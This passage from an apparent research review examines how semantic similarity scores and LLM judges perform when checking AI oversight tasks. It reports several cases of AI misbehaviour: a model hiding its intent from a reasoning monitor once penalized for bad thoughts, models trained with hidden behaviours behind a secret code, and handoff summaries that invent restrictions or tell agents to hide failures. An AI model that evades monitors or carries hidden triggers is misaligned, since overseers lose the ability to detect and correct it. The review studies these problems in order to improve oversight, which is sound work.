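A paraphrase that drops a reasoning step can also make the answer less probable, which could make ordinary reasoning look like a code. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write paraphrases that kept the original meaning and length, then repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash and got similar scores. The agreement makes it less likely that one paraphraser's habits caused the result, but both could still make the same kind of mistake. Filtering the paraphrases by embedding similarity would be a poor safeguard, because it favours those that keep the original wording, and the test depends on changing that wording.

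Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether LLM judges that look for the faulty step in an agent's record react to how that step is worded. A language model reworded the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. Human reviewers compared 60 of the rewrites with the originals and found 56 equivalent and 4 slightly different. At that rate, about 19 of the 285 would differ slightly. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to 4.9), and the slight differences are probably too few to have hidden a large effect of wording.

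### Answers before and after an update

When a developer updates a model, an overseer may want to know which of its answers have changed. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 devoted to how developers check this. The overseer needs to know whether the old and new responses are equivalent as answers to the same question, so the direction of comparison matters only if the overseer asks something narrower, such as whether the new answer has lost a warning.

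The nearest evidence comes from *VISTA*, which audits models that interpret images by grouping answers that entail each other. The researchers trained 15 model versions to be negative about a particular company and 15 others to describe it neutrally. The audit flagged 14 of the negative versions, 2 of the neutral ones, and 1 of 15 cases with untrained models. This suggests that such grouping can help distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. However, the audit compared each version with other models, not with its own predecessor.

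### Audits for suspiciously uniform answers

A model that always takes the same position on a disputed subject may have picked up a bias in training, or someone may have put it there. To look for such cases, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked five models 360 questions about 12 sensitive topics in *Propaganda AI*, asking each model every question six times. GPT-4o-mini grouped answers that entailed each other. The audit flagged a model on a question if its answers had a semantic entropy of 0.3 or less and at least 60% of the other models disagreed with it.

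With only six answers, that threshold is stricter than it looks. If all six fall into one group, the entropy is 0. If one answer falls outside the group, it is

−(5/6 log 5/6 + 1/6 log 1/6) = 0.45

A single wrong split is therefore enough to prevent a flag. The arithmetic also explains why Min and colleagues found the same 14 cases at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but 17 at 0.5.

Wrongly merging opposite answers from one model makes its varied positions look uniform, which can raise a false alarm. Merging opposite answers from different models hides their disagreement, so the audit can miss a model that differs from the rest. In one flagged case, Mistral-7B denied that any philosophical arguments support uncertainty about vaccination, while the other four models described such arguments. These answers share much of their wording, so grouping them by embeddings could have hidden the disagreement,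 although Min and colleagues did not test this.

When different models judged entailment, GPT-4o-mini flagged 17 cases and three open models flagged 14, 15 and 17. The two smaller models more often labeled a pair of answers neutral instead of contradictory, so they counted fewer disagreements. The choice of judge therefore affected borderline cases more than the overall result.

### Descriptions of a model's internals

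Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how further training had changed their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Each of the 100 test cases had a hidden topic that the model was supposed to mention only after a secret code. The researchers had chosen the topics, so they knew the right answers. An LLM judge rated how similar the model's guess was to the true topic, from 1 to 5.

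For one model, the new method averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. When Goel and colleagues replaced the judge with the cosine similarity of OpenAI embeddings, scaled to the same range, the method still beat these baselines on every model tested. The choice of metric mattered for single guesses but not for this conclusion, probably because the gaps were so large and averaging over many topics reduced the effect of individual errors.

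| Guess | True topic | LLM judge | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain (an internet meme) | 2 | 4.48 |

Goel and colleagues attribute the differences to shared words, which tend to raise the embedding score. The judge's ratings better reflected that Pythia was the oracle at Delphi, but its 4 for "statistics" is generous if an overseer needs to know exactly what a model has learned. In a second experiment, the true headline was about officials diverting library money to road repairs, which delayed literacy projects. The guess was that officials had delayed the road repairs, and the judge gave it 3 out of 5 because the scale gives credit for similar themes even when the details differ.

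A good score for the topic also doesn't show whether the method can identify the condition that triggers the behaviour. When Goel and colleagues trained the method to report that condition, a secret code, instead of the topic, it failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. An overseer would know what the hidden behaviour was without knowing when to expect it.

### A hypothetical check on 1,000 rewrites

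Suppose an agent system rewrites 1,000 instructions and changes the meaning of 50. Suppose also that a check correctly classifies 60% of the rewrites that change the meaning and 60% of those that don't, which is slightly better than the drift guard did at the best threshold Frias found.

| | Meaning changed | Meaning kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 30 | 380 | 410 |
| Check accepts the rewrite | 20 | 570 | 590 |
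| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 410 alarms (7.3%) are correct, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore them. Accepted rewrites are also only slightly more likely than rewrites in general to have kept their meaning, since 3.4% of them changed it, compared with 5% of all rewrites.

If software acts on every accepted rewrite, 20 altered instructions take effect. An agent that rewrites its instructions repeatedly is more likely to introduce a change that the check misses. If each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the probability of at least one such change in 20 rewrites is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

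When errors are rarer, an alarm is even less likely to be real. At the 1.2% rate for invented restrictions in handoff summaries, 12 of 1,000 summaries would contain one. The same check would catch about 7 of these and raise 395 false alarms. Even a check that was right 95% of the time would catch 11 and raise about 49 false alarms.

A check that catches 60% of errors on average can also miss nearly all errors of one type, such as "must" weakened to "should" in Frias's audit. If most of the 20 missed changes were of that kind, an agent might repeatedly treat obligations as optional without the check flagging it.

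### Training or selecting on the score

A score becomes less trustworthy as a check once developers use it to train or choose the system. Suppose one model restates instructions in plain words, with an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.75, and changes the meaning 1% of the time. Another copies most of the text, with an average of 0.95, but changes an important word 5% of the time. A developer who selects for high cosine similarity will choose the second model, and checking that choice with the same score won't reveal the mistake.

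Xu and Gao found a similar problem with LLM judges trained on a benchmark's own labels. Because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted errors, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. The trained judges scored 99.7–100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers changed where the reasoning stopped without moving the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9. The trained judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which could not be detected from their near-perfect scores on the original benchmark.

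Training can also make a system harder to oversee. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning led the model to hide its intent, so its reasoning looked better to a monitor even though it continued to misbehave.

Using one embedding model for two purposes doesn't always distort the results. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split sentences into separate claims for fact-checking. They used the same embedding model to remove duplicate claims and to score the rest, and recognized that this could favour systems suited to that model. When they used a different model to detect duplicates, the duplicate rate changed by at most 0.004 and the systems' ranking stayed the same. This is a weaker form of the problem, though, because the systems were not trained to raise the score.

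A check that was not used in training gives better evidence of improvement than the training score. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* reports that OpenAI found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries during training and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI says that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. If OpenAI used the same grader to train the model and to count the bad summaries, part of the drop could come from bad summaries that the grader no longer detects.

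### Ranking cases and approving them

Rough scores may be good enough to decide what people should review first. In the hypothetical, someone who reads the 410 flagged rewrites finds 30 changes, compared with about 20 in 410 chosen at random. Min and colleagues present their flags as candidates for review, not proof of intent. *VISTA* flagged 142 cases, 1.2% of the total, and human annotators confirmed 137 of them, but the number of cases it missed is unknown.

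This use still requires a score that ranks cases better than chance, and cosine similarity may not do that for rewritten instructions. Reviewers who start with the lowest scores may first see faithful rewrites in plain language and only later reach rewrites in which a one-word change reverses the meaning. Random review would then find more errors. When people chose between two outputs for the same sentence, Tran and colleagues' embedding score agreed with the majority in only 45 of 82 pairs. A score that can identify the better method when the gap is large, as in the weight-difference study, may be little help in choosing between two similar outputs.

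Reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases that the score ranks as safe. In the hypothetical, a sample of 100 accepted rewrites would contain between three and four changed ones on average, giving a rough estimate of what the check misses. Without such a sample, a team could wrongly conclude that there were no errors because the check raised no alarms.

Letting a rough score approve anything alone is riskiest when a mistake is hard to undo, as with an instruction to give a drug, because an accepted instruction may go unchecked until it has done harm. Using an LLM judge to check a single rewrite is affordable, but the judge needs testing too.

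A ban on automatic approval would be too strict where mistakes are minor and reversible. Tran and colleagues note that "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can have a cosine similarity of about 0.94, above their threshold of 0.92 for duplicates. Hiding one of these sentences from a list of search results does little harm if the reader can still open the full list, but deleting it from the only record of what an agent did could remove the fact that a reviewer needs.
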